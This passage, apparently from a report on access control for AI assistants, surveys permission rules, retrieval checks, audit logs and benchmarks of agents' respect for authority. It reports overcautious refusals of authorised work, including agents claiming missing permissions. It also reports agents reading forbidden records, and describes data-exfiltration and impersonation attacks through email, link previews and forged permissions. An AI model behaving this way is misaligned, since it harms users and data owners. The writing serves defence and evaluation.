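| Totals from many sessions | The deployer or a regulator | Whether some kinds of answer are unusually common | They cannot correct a single case |

The totals can already be computed on a moderate scale. Tandon (2026) describes Google systems that run a small model in trusted execution environments over up to about 100,000 inputs at a time, though limits on speed and memory make larger models difficult to run.

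An encrypted copy would preserve the most evidence, even if the operator could not read it. Google's service used to erase all context at the end of each task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google now plans to keep that context in encrypted storage and hold the keys only on users' devices. This suits data that belongs to the user, but if Alice held the key in Ben's case, she could open the sealed complaints of three companies.

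The parties could instead divide the key, as Stephenson and colleagues propose for inventions. Alice's company, the company that owns the complaint and an independent ombudsman might each hold a share. If any two shares open the record, the two companies can read it without the ombudsman. If all three shares are needed, the company that owns the complaint can block a review. Requiring the ombudsman's share and one company's share avoids both problems, but a dishonest ombudsman could then open the record with only one company's help.

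Any retained copy could leak, and an inventor would take this into account. Return to the invention that is worth £700,000 to its inventor if there is a deal and £400,000 otherwise. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a deal, and that after a failed negotiation the retained record leaks with probability r, which makes the invention worthless to the inventor. Disclosure is worthwhile if

0.1 × 700,000 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × 400,000 > 400,000

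which means r < 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A well-protected record would probably meet that standard. If the chance of a deal is only one in a hundred, r must stay below about 0.8 per cent, and the inventor might reasonably insist on deletion.

An inventor and an investor can make that choice for themselves, since they would suffer most of the harm from an agent's mistake. Ben never agreed to the erasure. In a TCME, the parties who supply the data or want the answer settle the terms, and he is not one of them.

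## Access rules that tie the system to its users' permissions

Alice's company could have avoided the mistake about Ben by keeping the complaint file, which Alice may not read, out of the model's input. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. The assistant treated the complaint file as protected knowledge. In a stricter design, a document can contribute to an answer only if everyone who requests or receives the answer may read it.

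Write R(x) for the set of documents that x may read. If a is the assistant, u the user and r₁ to rₙ the recipients of the output, the model's input may contain only documents in the intersection

C = R(a) ∩ R(u) ∩ R(r₁) ∩ … ∩ R(rₙ)

Suppose the permissions at Alice's company are as follows:

| Document | Assistant may read | Alice may read | Ben may read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
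| Project notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice's mailbox | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed complaint file | Yes | No | No |

If only Alice receives the staffing advice, C contains the skills register and the project notes. If she also asks the assistant to send Ben an explanation, C contains only the skills register. The complaint file is excluded in both cases, so it cannot be the reason Ben loses the assignment, and Alice can open everything the advice is based on. Because C also depends on the assistant's own permissions, a staffing tool cannot read Alice's mailbox, as it could with a credential that had all of her rights.

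The rule does less for Ben as the affected person. If the project notes contain an error about him, the assistant may still use them in advice that only Alice receives. She can find the error, but he depends on her to look for it.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue for this design in a 2025 position paper. They say a system should check the permissions of every user involved before any content reaches the model, though they don't discuss the assistant's own permissions. They argue that other defences, such as filters for suspicious requests, work only some of the time. In the email attack described earlier, a project's confidential revenue figure of $7 million left the company disguised as a proposal to meet on 7 May, which few filters would catch. If the system leaves out documents that the sender, Bob, is not allowed to read, the model never receives the figure. As the one exception,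 Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice explicitly consent, when she reviews the draft, to using a document that Bob cannot open.

### A test on an assistant's memory

An assistant that takes part in many conversations needs the same rule for what it remembers. In Liu's (2026) *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, each remembered item has a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The item can enter the model's input later only if everyone now present is on that list. Something Alice said in a group with Bob can therefore come up when Bob talks to the assistant alone, but something she said privately cannot. Adding a person to a conversation can only reduce what the assistant may use. If the software cannot establish who is present, it uses only public items.

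Liu tested two versions on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 inputs that the two versions assembled contained a forbidden item, whereas a search by relevance alone included at least one in 82 per cent of its inputs. Because the design excludes forbidden items, their absence mainly confirms that the code works.

More surprisingly, the restricted system was also more useful when other people's facts competed for space in the results. It found 97 per cent of the evidence that a question required and that those present were entitled to see. The unrestricted search found only 67 per cent, because forbidden facts about other people took up places among the five items it retrieved.

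Liu also counted answers that gave one person's information in place of another's, which is close to what happened to Ben. The unrestricted search produced 7 such answers in nearly 10,000, and the restricted versions produced none. These numbers are too small for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference.

### Fine-tuned models

Once a model has learned from a document, the system cannot exclude that document when answering a particular question. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the whole fine-tuned model, so a person may use it only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Feldman considered the same requirement unworkable for intelligence agencies. Bhatt and colleagues make it more manageable by choosing the documents and the users together.

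Suppose a company has four documents with these access-control lists:

- Document 1: Alice, Bob, Charlie
- Document 2: Alice, Charlie
- Document 3: Alice
- Document 4: Alice, Charlie

The company wants one model that covers many documents and serves many people. A permitted pairing is a group of users and a group of documents such that every user in it may read every document in it. (Mathematicians call this a biclique.) One way to compare pairings is to count the links between users and documents:

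| Users served | Documents they may all read | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Alice, Charlie | 1, 2, 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

In the largest pairing, the model is trained on Documents 1, 2 and 4 and serves Alice and Charlie. Bob cannot use it, although he may read Document 1. The model is not trained on Document 3, which Alice may read, but the assistant can still retrieve it for her. If she asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant has to switch to a general model that has not been trained on the company's private files.

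Finding the largest pairing is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a fast general method, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access-control list, their algorithm finds the documents open to everyone on it, adds any other users who may read all of those documents, and counts the links. It then keeps the largest pairing that meets a minimum number of users and documents. This works well when a few lists govern most of the files, but it can miss the largest pairing overall. If one document is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie and another to Alice, Bob and Dana, the shortcut finds pairings with three links, while training on both documents for Alice and Bob would give four.

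Microsoft's fine-tuning product, Copilot Tuning, uses a version of this method. In the simpler case that Bhatt and colleagues describe, an administrator names the intended users, and the software selects the documents that all of them may read. Naming the users first is often better, because the number of links is a poor guide to usefulness. Fifty staff notices open to 10,000 employees make 500,000 links, and 5,000 design documents open to 40 engineers make only 200,000. A model trained on the design documents would probably still be more useful.

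Bhatt and colleagues give no figures for how much quality a model loses when it trains on fewer documents. They also leave changes in permissions to future work. If Charlie loses access to Document 4, the company must either stop him from using the model or retrain it without that document.

They consider a less drastic alternative, differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model comes out almost the same with or without any one record. But a confidential pay policy may appear in hundreds of related documents. They argue that hiding all of them would take so much noise that the model would no longer be useful.

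### Where to run the check

The system has to check the user's permissions before the model reads anything, either on the results of a search or inside the database during the search. If it checks only the output, a sealed file can already have shaped the advice.

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for a permissions tool, describes how to check permissions after a search. The search software collects candidate documents, OpenFGA checks whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted documents go to the model. This protects the documents, but it can leave the model with very little text. If a search returns 25 passages and the user may open only one, the model gets one passage, even if hundreds of relevant passages that the user may read ranked just below those 25.

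Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Filtering the results after the search kept all the relevant passages in a collection of 100, 10 per cent of them in a collection of 1,000, and 0.2 per cent in a collection of 50,000. Databases that apply the permission filter during the search avoid the loss. Filtering afterwards caused no loss in Liu's tests, but the search fetched 20 items and at most eight were competing. The loss depends on how much forbidden material ranks above what the user may see.

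*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems and concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a study by Rohith Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1 per cent of queries. In the memory tests, however, the late filter let no unauthorised material reach the model. The two studies may count exposure differently. Namboothiri argues that a system should check permissions before any trained component handles the text, and a late filter may run only after a model has re-ranked the results.

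The survey's main example of an early check is row-level security, in which the database controls which rows of a table each user can see. The survey reports that this cut leakage between tenants, the separate organisations or departments that share a system, from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. The result comes from an experiment in *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. The 0.2 per cent amounts to two queries, and the researchers produced those leaks by simulating bugs in an application's filter, so the figure does not show how often real systems leak.

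The query that Budigi and Sirigiri publish has the permission condition written into it, so a programmer could leave the condition out of the next query, although they write that nobody can forget the filter in their design. Row-level security in the strict sense attaches the condition to the table, so the database applies it to every query from an ordinary account. That should be safer, but their experiment provides little evidence about the difference.

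Arceo and Narsing provide better evidence for early checks. They sent 90 hostile requests, some of which tried to override the system's instructions or impersonate someone with more authority. Without a permission check, 62 to 80 per cent of the requests retrieved another tenant's data. None did with the check, because the wording of a request does not change what the user may read. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. It has to run on the organisation's server, since a user could alter software on their own machine to skip it.

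Checking permissions once at the start is not enough if the system has other ways of fetching text. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) studied systems that search for passages and then follow links in a knowledge graph, a map of the people, companies and systems that the documents mention. For example, an engineer might ask what a login service depends on. The search correctly returns one of her own company's documents, which mentions a supplier. The graph links that supplier to another company's confidential incident reports, and the software adds those to the model's input.

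In Thornton's artificial collection, 334 of 350 ordinary questions brought in unauthorised material this way, although the initial search leaked nothing. The same happened with 139 of 200 questions about the energy company Enron's emails, which were divided by department, and with 17 of 200 about companies' annual reports. Checking permissions again on everything reached through the graph stopped all the leaks and took less than a millisecond. It also removed the shared entries for people and suppliers, some of which might have helped the model answer.

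The recipients can also change after a system retrieves documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes a flaw in Anthropic software that connected AI agents to the workplace chat service Slack. An attacker could make an agent with an administrator's permissions read sensitive files and put their contents into a web link. Slack automatically fetched the link to create a preview, which sent the data to the attacker's server. A check during retrieval would not have counted that server as a recipient. So before a system sends an answer, it needs to compare the actual destinations with the ones it used to select the documents.

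### Wrong labels and wrong identities

All these checks rely on labels that record who owns a document and how sensitive it is. Liu and colleagues write that defences for graph-based retrieval remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of labels are randomly wrong, citing Thornton's study. However, Thornton reports no leaks when up to 5 per cent of sensitivity labels were wrong, or when up to 10 per cent of the metadata was forged. Thornton attributes the first result to a separate check on which tenant owns each document, since wrong sensitivity labels do not affect that check.

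That explanation gives Alice's company little reassurance, because every document there may have the same owner. If somebody labels the complaint file "internal" instead of "restricted", it passes Thornton's check for anyone cleared for internal documents. The survey's warning is therefore reasonable, even though the study it cites found no such leaks.

The survey's own experiment supports the warning better. Liu and colleagues tested a permission filter on 192 documents. When 12.5 per cent of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open, models again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4 to 12.5 per cent of cases, close to the share of missing labels. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent these leaks but would also hide harmless documents until somebody labelled them.

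Identities can also be wrong. Liu warns that if the software matches an account to the wrong person, it will correctly apply the rule to that person. If the company's directory merges Ben with someone who has the same name, each could receive answers based on the other's files.

### What the rule costs

Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions keeps out true warnings as well as false ones. If the complaint had been about the right Ben and described how he threatened a client, an assistant that follows Alice's permissions might still recommend him for an important client because it couldn't read the complaint.

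The head of personnel could still review such assignments with an assistant that answers only her. Because she would be both the user and the only recipient, the rule would allow the assistant to use the complaint file, and someone who has seen the evidence could answer for the decision.

Many questions require some data that the user may see and some that the user may not. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with AI systems that query company databases, lists three possible responses: refuse, answer from the permitted data and say so, or ask the user to narrow the question. If Alice can see only her team's nine salaries and asks for the company's average, the assistant could decline, give her team's average and label it as such, or suggest that she ask about her team. Telling her that it left something out can reveal that a restricted record exists. The company could avoid this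 by attaching the same notice to every answer, saying that the answer draws only on documents the user may open.

A strict system can use the least data when the recipient is outside the company. A client may have no right to open any of the company's files, so the system could draft a reply to the client only from their own correspondence and public material. Alice could consent to the use of each further document, but if the system asks her twenty times a day, she may start to agree without reading the requests.

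Permissions can also be wrong from the start. A personnel officer might open a folder to the whole company to save time, and nobody might notice for years. An assistant that searches everything Alice may read will find it at once. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found that it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Their rule does not find or correct faulty access-control lists, and they acknowledge that companies have to do so.

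Finally, combining documents that a user may read can reveal something their owners never meant that user to know. Liu restricts each stored summary to people who may read all of its sources. Suppose Alice and the finance director may read a department's monthly wage bill, while Alice and the head of personnel may read its list of new starters. Only Alice may then read a summary that combines the two, but she can still work out the new employee's pay, as in the earlier example.

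The company could instead forbid the assistant from reporting any pay figure that covers fewer than five people. But the March and April totals would both pass that test, and the difference between them would still be one person's salary.

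## Tests of whether models respect the limits of authority

Many permissions depend on facts that change from one request to the next, so a deployer cannot always write down in advance who may read what. The deployer may instead give the assistant wide access and let the model judge whether each request is allowed. Several research groups have tested how well models do this.

### The same request, allowed and forbidden

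The earlier example of a payment to a new recipient came from DeputyBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks with two versions each. The agent uses simulated business tools to access policies, approvals and customer records. In 98 of the tasks, the two versions start with identical text and differ only in a fact in the company's records. For example, the recipient of a payment has passed verification in one version but not in the other. Zhao and Lin count a pair as passed only if the agent completes the work in the authorised version and does nothing forbidden in either.

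An agent that relies only on the wording cannot tell the two versions apart. If it always agrees or always refuses, it is right half the time but passes no pairs. If it chooses at random each time, it passes a quarter of the pairs on average. To do better, it has to look up the deciding fact, but in 42 of the tasks it may open some records only if a condition holds.

The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8 per cent of the pairs, and the worst passed 10.3 per cent. The top two had nearly the same pass rate but failed in opposite ways.

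| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 72.2% | 10.3% |
| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Unauthorised requests where the only violation was a forbidden read | 5.7% | 34.3% |
| Authorised requests it explicitly refused | 31.8% | 7.3% |

Gemini 4 Neon never made a forbidden payment, export or disclosure, but in about a third of the unauthorised versions it opened a record it had no right to open before correctly refusing the request. Anyone who saw only the refusals would count these runs as successes, and the model would have passed 92.7 per cent of the pairs. The user gets no sign that the agent has read the record, which may remain in the model's input and affect later answers.

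Which model scores higher depends on the weight given to such reads, which is a policy choice. If only 20 of the 100 tasks restricted reading, the same success rates would give Gemini 4 Neon about 78 per cent and GPT 6.2 Astra about 55 per cent.

Across all the models, 78.3 per cent of the 1,115 violations in unauthorised versions were premature reads, most of them at the agent's first step. Only 9.3 per cent were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the facts it needed. So the models could usually apply a rule, but they often didn't look for one before opening a record.

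A smaller experiment supports this explanation. On 12 new tasks that restricted reading, four models passed between 31 and 86 per cent of the pairs. When Zhao and Lin added a checklist of about sixty words, all four passed at least 97 per cent. The checklist gave the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions held. However, whoever writes the checklist must already know which policy applies, which the agents had failed to work out. Zhao and Lin did not test a general instruction to check for permission first.

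They also chose the 100 main tasks partly by testing them on models, so 59.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed in an ordinary office.

### Telling the model who may do what

The agents in DeputyBench had to find out for themselves what the user was allowed to do. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when the software gives them this information. They first examined four programs from the OpenClaw family, open-source software that connects language models to chat services and tools. None of the four gave the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions.

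One benchmark has 135 pairs of situations at a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified employee in one situation and an unverified outsider in the other, and the agent should send the list only in the first. In other pairs, the user's permissions differ instead, and the request comes either from the user or from a verified colleague's memo.

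The main score, *joint pass*, is the share of pairs in which the model carries out the authorised request and does not carry out the forbidden one. Siu and colleagues tested ten models from spring 2026 and gave them different information about authority:

| What the model received | Right in both halves | Acted in neither | Acted in both | Wrong in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information about authority | 5.8% | 34.4% | 55.2% | 4.7% |
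| The source of each text, and whether it was verified | 20.1% | 34.3% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| A list of permissions | 45.9% | 37.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 36.2% | 13.6% | 0.9% |

In the first row the models cannot tell the two halves apart, so the 5.8 per cent is only random variation. The models left forbidden requests alone 40 per cent of the time without information about authority and 86 per cent of the time with both kinds. The information barely affected how they handled authorised requests, and they failed 37 to 39 per cent of those in every condition.

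Siu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the software blocked every forbidden action. Pairs in which the model acted both times would then pass, raising joint pass from 49.3 to 62.9 per cent (49.3 + 13.6). The remaining pairs would still fail, because blocking can't make a model do the authorised work. The same calculation for the first row gives 61.0 per cent (5.8 + 55.2). With a perfect check in place, telling the model about authority therefore adds only about two points on average, though it helped some models far more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9 per cent of authorised requests without the information and 60.0 per cent with it.

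In a sample of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused in 22 per cent because the material was sensitive, giving reasons such as "this is HR data". In another 12 per cent, it claimed that a permission was missing although the software had not reported one missing. Some of the failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns. Excluding the runs that hit this limit, the models given both kinds of information completed 66.7 per cent of authorised requests. Some newer models still refuse authorised requests, as GPT 6.2 Astra did in DeputyBench.

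The pairs with two different memo authors are the hardest for a fixed check. The user is allowed to send the contact list in both halves of each pair, so a list of permissions gives the same result for both. A check would have to identify which text led the model to act, so the software must track where each instruction came from. The figure of 62.9 per cent is based on the assumptions that the software can do this and that a verified colleague may give the agent work. Some firms would not accept the second assumption.

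Information in the prompt can also be forged. When the researchers put a false source label or a false permission inside a document, models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

### Secrets kept by accident

An assistant may reveal few secrets because it is bad at finding them. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated 50 people over 15 days and gave each a personal assistant that remembers only what its owner took part in or witnessed. In the permission test, someone other than the owner asks the assistant for information. For example, Bob might ask Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment. The test has 73 such questions that the assistant should decline and 71 others that it should answer. Zhang and Ma ran the test with five small open models and several systems for storing and searching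 memories.

With the ordinary memory systems, the models revealed the protected fact in at most 19 per cent of the cases where they should have declined. But only 0.6 per cent of the replies that did not reveal it were refusals on grounds of access. In 71.9 per cent, the model said it didn't know, and nearly all the rest were wrong or irrelevant. When the models were allowed to answer, every combination of model and memory system, with one exception, answered at most 3 per cent of the questions correctly.

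Zhang and Ma then put the relevant conversation directly into the models' input. The models now revealed between 75 and 99 per cent of the facts they should have withheld. Adding a marker with the correct decision, "deny" or "allow", made almost no difference. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and a leading system might well do better.

A leakage rate is therefore the product of two quantities:

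leakage rate = P(the secret reaches the model) × P(the model reveals it, once it has it)

Suppose a company's search system finds a secret 20 per cent of the time and the model reveals 90 per cent of the secrets found. The leakage rate is 18 per cent. If the company buys a better search system that finds the secret 90 per cent of the time, leakage rises to 81 per cent, although the model still reveals the same share of the secrets found. A low leakage rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the model leaks a secret that is certainly in its input, and how many permitted questions it answers.

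Zhang and Ma combine the last of these, the share a of permitted questions that the assistant answers correctly, with the share w of forbidden questions on which it withholds the fact. The score is 2wa/(w + a). An assistant with w = 0.95 and a = 0.03 scores only about 0.06, and one that refuses everything scores 0.

The score also depends on how hard the attacker tries to get the secret. Of the 118 studies of protections that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 51 gave the attacker a single question and only 11 let the attacker ask several and adapt them to the replies. In nearly all the studies, researchers tested their own defences, and 108 studies reported an improvement. Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that removed wording copied from protected documents. It stopped the copying of long passages, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48 per cent of the hidden facts from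 one model, because the model could paraphrase them.

### Filters that learn the rules

A deployer can also give the decision to a separate model. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) designed a filter so that a company could update it by rewriting a plain-language description of each job. The filter judges the user's question and then the answer. Company data is rarely available for research, so they used the game Dungeons & Dragons, with 603 spells as the documents and character classes as the jobs. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not about a healing spell that belongs to clerics.

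The best version of ARBITER decided 85 per cent of 389 requests correctly. A fixed filter that matched the user's class against labels on the documents scored 91 per cent. A filter that refused everything would have scored 67 per cent, because 261 of the requests were forbidden. The six-point gap understates the difference in security, because the published error rates imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the forbidden requests and the fixed filter about 5. Both blocked roughly a quarter of the permitted requests. Some of the fixed filter's leaks occurred because the model already knew the spells from its training.

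In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow access rules, using questions paired with job roles at imaginary organisations of 20 roles. The best model on one collection of questions was right 90.0 per cent of the time, and another model was right 89.3 per cent of the time on a second collection, but they wrongly granted 18.9 and 25.2 per cent of unauthorised requests respectively. They recognised almost every role from outside the organisation, but when the role was real and had no right to the answer, they refused only 81 and 75 per cent of the time. This second case is the more realistic risk, because it includes employees with genuine accounts and the wrong permissions.

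Models also made mistakes when users falsely claimed authority, for instance by pretending to have the chief executive's permission. A model that had seen no such claims in training handled 70 per cent of them correctly, and training on similar attempts raised this to 87 per cent. Almheiri and colleagues did not examine how to change the roles after training, although real organisations change them often.

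A filter can miss a confidential question that doesn't name the project it concerns. A car engineer, for example, might reveal a design weakness by asking why a door bracket has to move, without naming the car. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained to stop confidential questions from Korean car engineers before they reached an outside company's model. It caught 99.01 per cent of the sensitive questions that contained a project name. When the researchers added 90 questions without project names, the share it caught across the whole set fell to 74.35 per cent, which implies that it caught 42 of the 90.

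A human expert caught 76.44 per cent of the same mixed set, so a better filter might not help much. As in DeputyBench, the wording leaves out some of the information needed to decide the case.

Learned filters work better when someone gives them the rule. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a model checked finished answers using a description of what the recipient was allowed to know and the names of the forbidden fields. It could delete text or refuse, but not rewrite. Complete disclosures fell by about 99 per cent. Zhao and Lin's checklist had a similar effect, and both methods depend on someone working out the rule beforehand.

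#### Steering the model from inside

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, argue that access control governs what reaches a model but not what the model does with it. They therefore intervene in the model's internal state, the thousands of numbers with which it represents the text as it writes. They found that a change in the user's permissions shifts these numbers mostly in a few directions. In one model, 17 dimensions out of 4,096 accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. PERMIT adjusts the state h in those directions only:

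h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

R extracts the part of the state that varies with permissions, ψ adjusts that part for the user's permission level, and Rᵀ maps the change back into the full state. α sets the strength of the adjustment. If α is too low, the model reveals restricted information, and if it is too high, the model also omits information the user is allowed to see.

Sun and colleagues tested two small models on hospital records with four permission levels. Given no rules, the models leaked restricted information in about 97 per cent of answers. With the rules in the prompt, they leaked it in 9.0 and 42.2 per cent. The better version of PERMIT, the researchers' own method, cut these rates to 0 and 2.5 per cent and kept most of the permitted content. When a user pretended to be an administrator, one model leaked restricted information 1.0 per cent of the time with PERMIT and 14.0 per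 cent with rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control.

Their argument about use fits Ben's case, but their test counts only restricted facts that appear in the answer, so it would miss the use of the complaint file, as would Feldman's proposed rule. DeputyBench would miss it too, because the company had permitted the assistant to open the file.

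### Fixed checks or judgement

The best argument for using a model's judgement is that no list of rules can cover every situation. A newer policy may override an older one, or a customer may have agreed to one use of her data but not another. A fixed filter also depends on labels that people have to keep up to date, whereas a model can read a new job description immediately.

Ordinary software can check some facts even when they change often. In DeputyBench, the deciding facts are in the company's own records, so once someone has written the rule, software can look up whether a recipient has passed verification before it releases the bank details. Judgement is needed where nobody has written a rule, or where the answer depends on what a document means or on who asked for what.

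The measurements support using fixed checks wherever possible. Row-level security and the intersection rule give the same answer however a user words the request. A learned filter may give a different answer each time, so a determined user can keep rewording the request. ARBITER let through 9 per cent of forbidden requests. If each rewording had that same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but a user who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than this estimate suggests.

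A model and a fixed access check can work together if the model can refuse requests that the check allows but cannot override the check's refusals. The model might then stop a request that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and its mistakes could not give anyone access to a file that the check blocks. It would still wrongly refuse some authorised work, perhaps a lot if it behaves like the models in SudoBench. A user who cannot see the restricted record cannot tell whether a refusal is correct, so she needs a way to refer it to someone who can open the record and decide.

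## What audit logs record and what they have missed

Whoever reviews the advice about Ben has to know which of perhaps twenty documents to open, and neither Alice's question nor the answer mentions a complaint. The head of personnel can use the audit log to find the right file only if the log is detailed enough.

### Two entries for the same advice

Suppose Alice asked her question at 10:42 on 3 March. A poor log and a good one might hold the following:

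| What a reviewer needs | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requester | Missing | Alice, signed in, request 8841 |
| The agent | "Assistant" | Staffing assistant, with its version and the model's version |
| The permission used | Missing | The assistant's service account |
| The records read | "20 results" | 20 record numbers, each with a version and a hash, including complaint C-117, version 4 |
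| The output | "Success" | A stored copy of the advice to send Carla and the refusal to say why |
| Human approval | Missing | Alice accepted at 10:49 and had the right to open 19 of the 20 records |

The weak entry proves only that the assistant ran a search. With the adequate one, the head of personnel can go straight to C-117.

The version matters because files change. Suppose she adds the namesake's staff number to the complaint on 10 March. An investigator who opens the file in April will see that it concerns another man, and may conclude that the assistant ignored a plain warning. The version number shows that the assistant read the file before the correction. The investigator can use the hash to check whether an archived copy matches the file the assistant read.

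The permission helps to show where the fault lies. If somebody added the service account to the complaint's access-control list by accident, the company has to correct the list, but if the company added it deliberately, it has to defend that policy. The note about the 19 records keeps readers from assuming that Alice checked the twentieth before giving her approval.

If the entry also included the staff numbers of the people Alice was choosing between and the staff number on each personnel record, a program could flag the mismatch without anyone opening the complaint.

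Even a full entry does not show whether the complaint changed the advice. To let an investigator rerun the request without the file, the company must also keep the question, the model's instructions and the settings. (A sealed environment that erases its sessions leaves none of this unless its designers added a receipt.)

Microsoft's audit record for Copilot is much closer to the adequate entry. The common fields that Microsoft lists include the user, the time, the agent and its version, the model, and each file or message that Copilot opened, with its sensitivity label. They do not include the file's version, the permission used or any human approval. Omitting the permission matters less here, because Copilot is supposed to work within the user's own rights.

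Data owners also need to be able to search a log for uses of their data. Alice's manager might want to know what the assistant read for Alice, but the head of personnel needs to know who has received advice based on C-117. Microsoft tells auditors to export Copilot's records and filter them offline if they want to filter by the resources it accessed. Alice's company could instead alert the head of personnel whenever the assistant used a sealed file. She would then know to look without anyone having to tell her, as long as the alerts were rare enough for her to read them.

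### The missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that depended on Copilot's audit log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any log entry for that file. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that this happened when the answer did not link to its source, and that a user could cause it deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without the log showing which ones.

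Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft on 4 July. Three days later, Microsoft's tracking page showed that its staff were trying to reproduce it, and by 10 July the behaviour had already changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track flaws. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he pointed to its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical". heise online's *AI assistant* notes that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Korman accepts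 that the second answer fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. Microsoft has since issued a CVE for a Copilot flaw that required no customer action, in Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

Microsoft's account comes mainly from the replies Korman quotes. A Register headline, listed in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, called the company "mum", but its rating and its fix imply that it accepted the flaw was real. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) provides independent evidence that the fix worked. In its test, Copilot was asked to summarise a document without linking to it, and the log now listed the files Copilot had used.

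The flaw may have lasted for a year or more. After reporting it, Korman learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already found and disclosed it. According to heise online, Bargury described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Korman thinks any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. He infers this from how easily he found the flaw by accident, and has no count of the missing entries.

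Microsoft's reason for silence, that customers did not need to act, is weak because the update corrected future entries but could not restore the missing ones. A company that had cleared an employee in May because the log contained no suspicious reads would have good reason to reopen the case. Korman adds that hospitals and other regulated organisations rely on these logs to meet their legal duties.

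The flaw hid only reads that the signed-in user had a right to make, because Copilot could not open anything that the user couldn't. Some of the press summaries in the OECD's monitor wrongly describe it as a way to reach unauthorised data. The same flaw would be worse with asymmetric access. Alice has no right to open the complaint, so nobody would suspect that its contents had influenced her decision, and the log might hold the only evidence that they had.

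### Which system should write the record

When a person opens a file in Microsoft's cloud, the log shows a file-access entry. When Copilot reads the file for her, the log shows only a record of her conversation with Copilot, with the file listed in it. Korman thinks this is right, since the user did not open the file herself. But when the conversation record left out a file, no other entry showed that Copilot had read it.

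The layer that serves the data is better placed to record what it releases. A file store has to process every request for a file, however the user words the question and whatever the model writes in its answer. If the store writes a log entry before it releases a file, and withholds the file when it cannot write one, the assistant cannot obtain the contents without being logged.

The file store does not receive Alice's question or the assistant's advice, so the assistant still has to keep its own record. If that record and the file store's use the same request number, a program can compare them. If the file store released 20 documents for request 8841 and the assistant listed only 19, the program would detect the missing one that day, and nobody would have to wait for a researcher to find it by chance.

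An assistant can use a file's text without reading it from the file store, and the store's log will miss that use. If the assistant searches an index, it gets the text from a copy, so the index needs a log as well. Or suppose the assistant fetched complaint C-117 at 9:10 for the head of personnel and reused its stored copy for Alice at 10:42. The file store's log would show only the 9:10 read for the head of personnel. If a model learned the complaint in training, it could use the complaint without reading the file, and no access log could show that it had.

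### One account for many people

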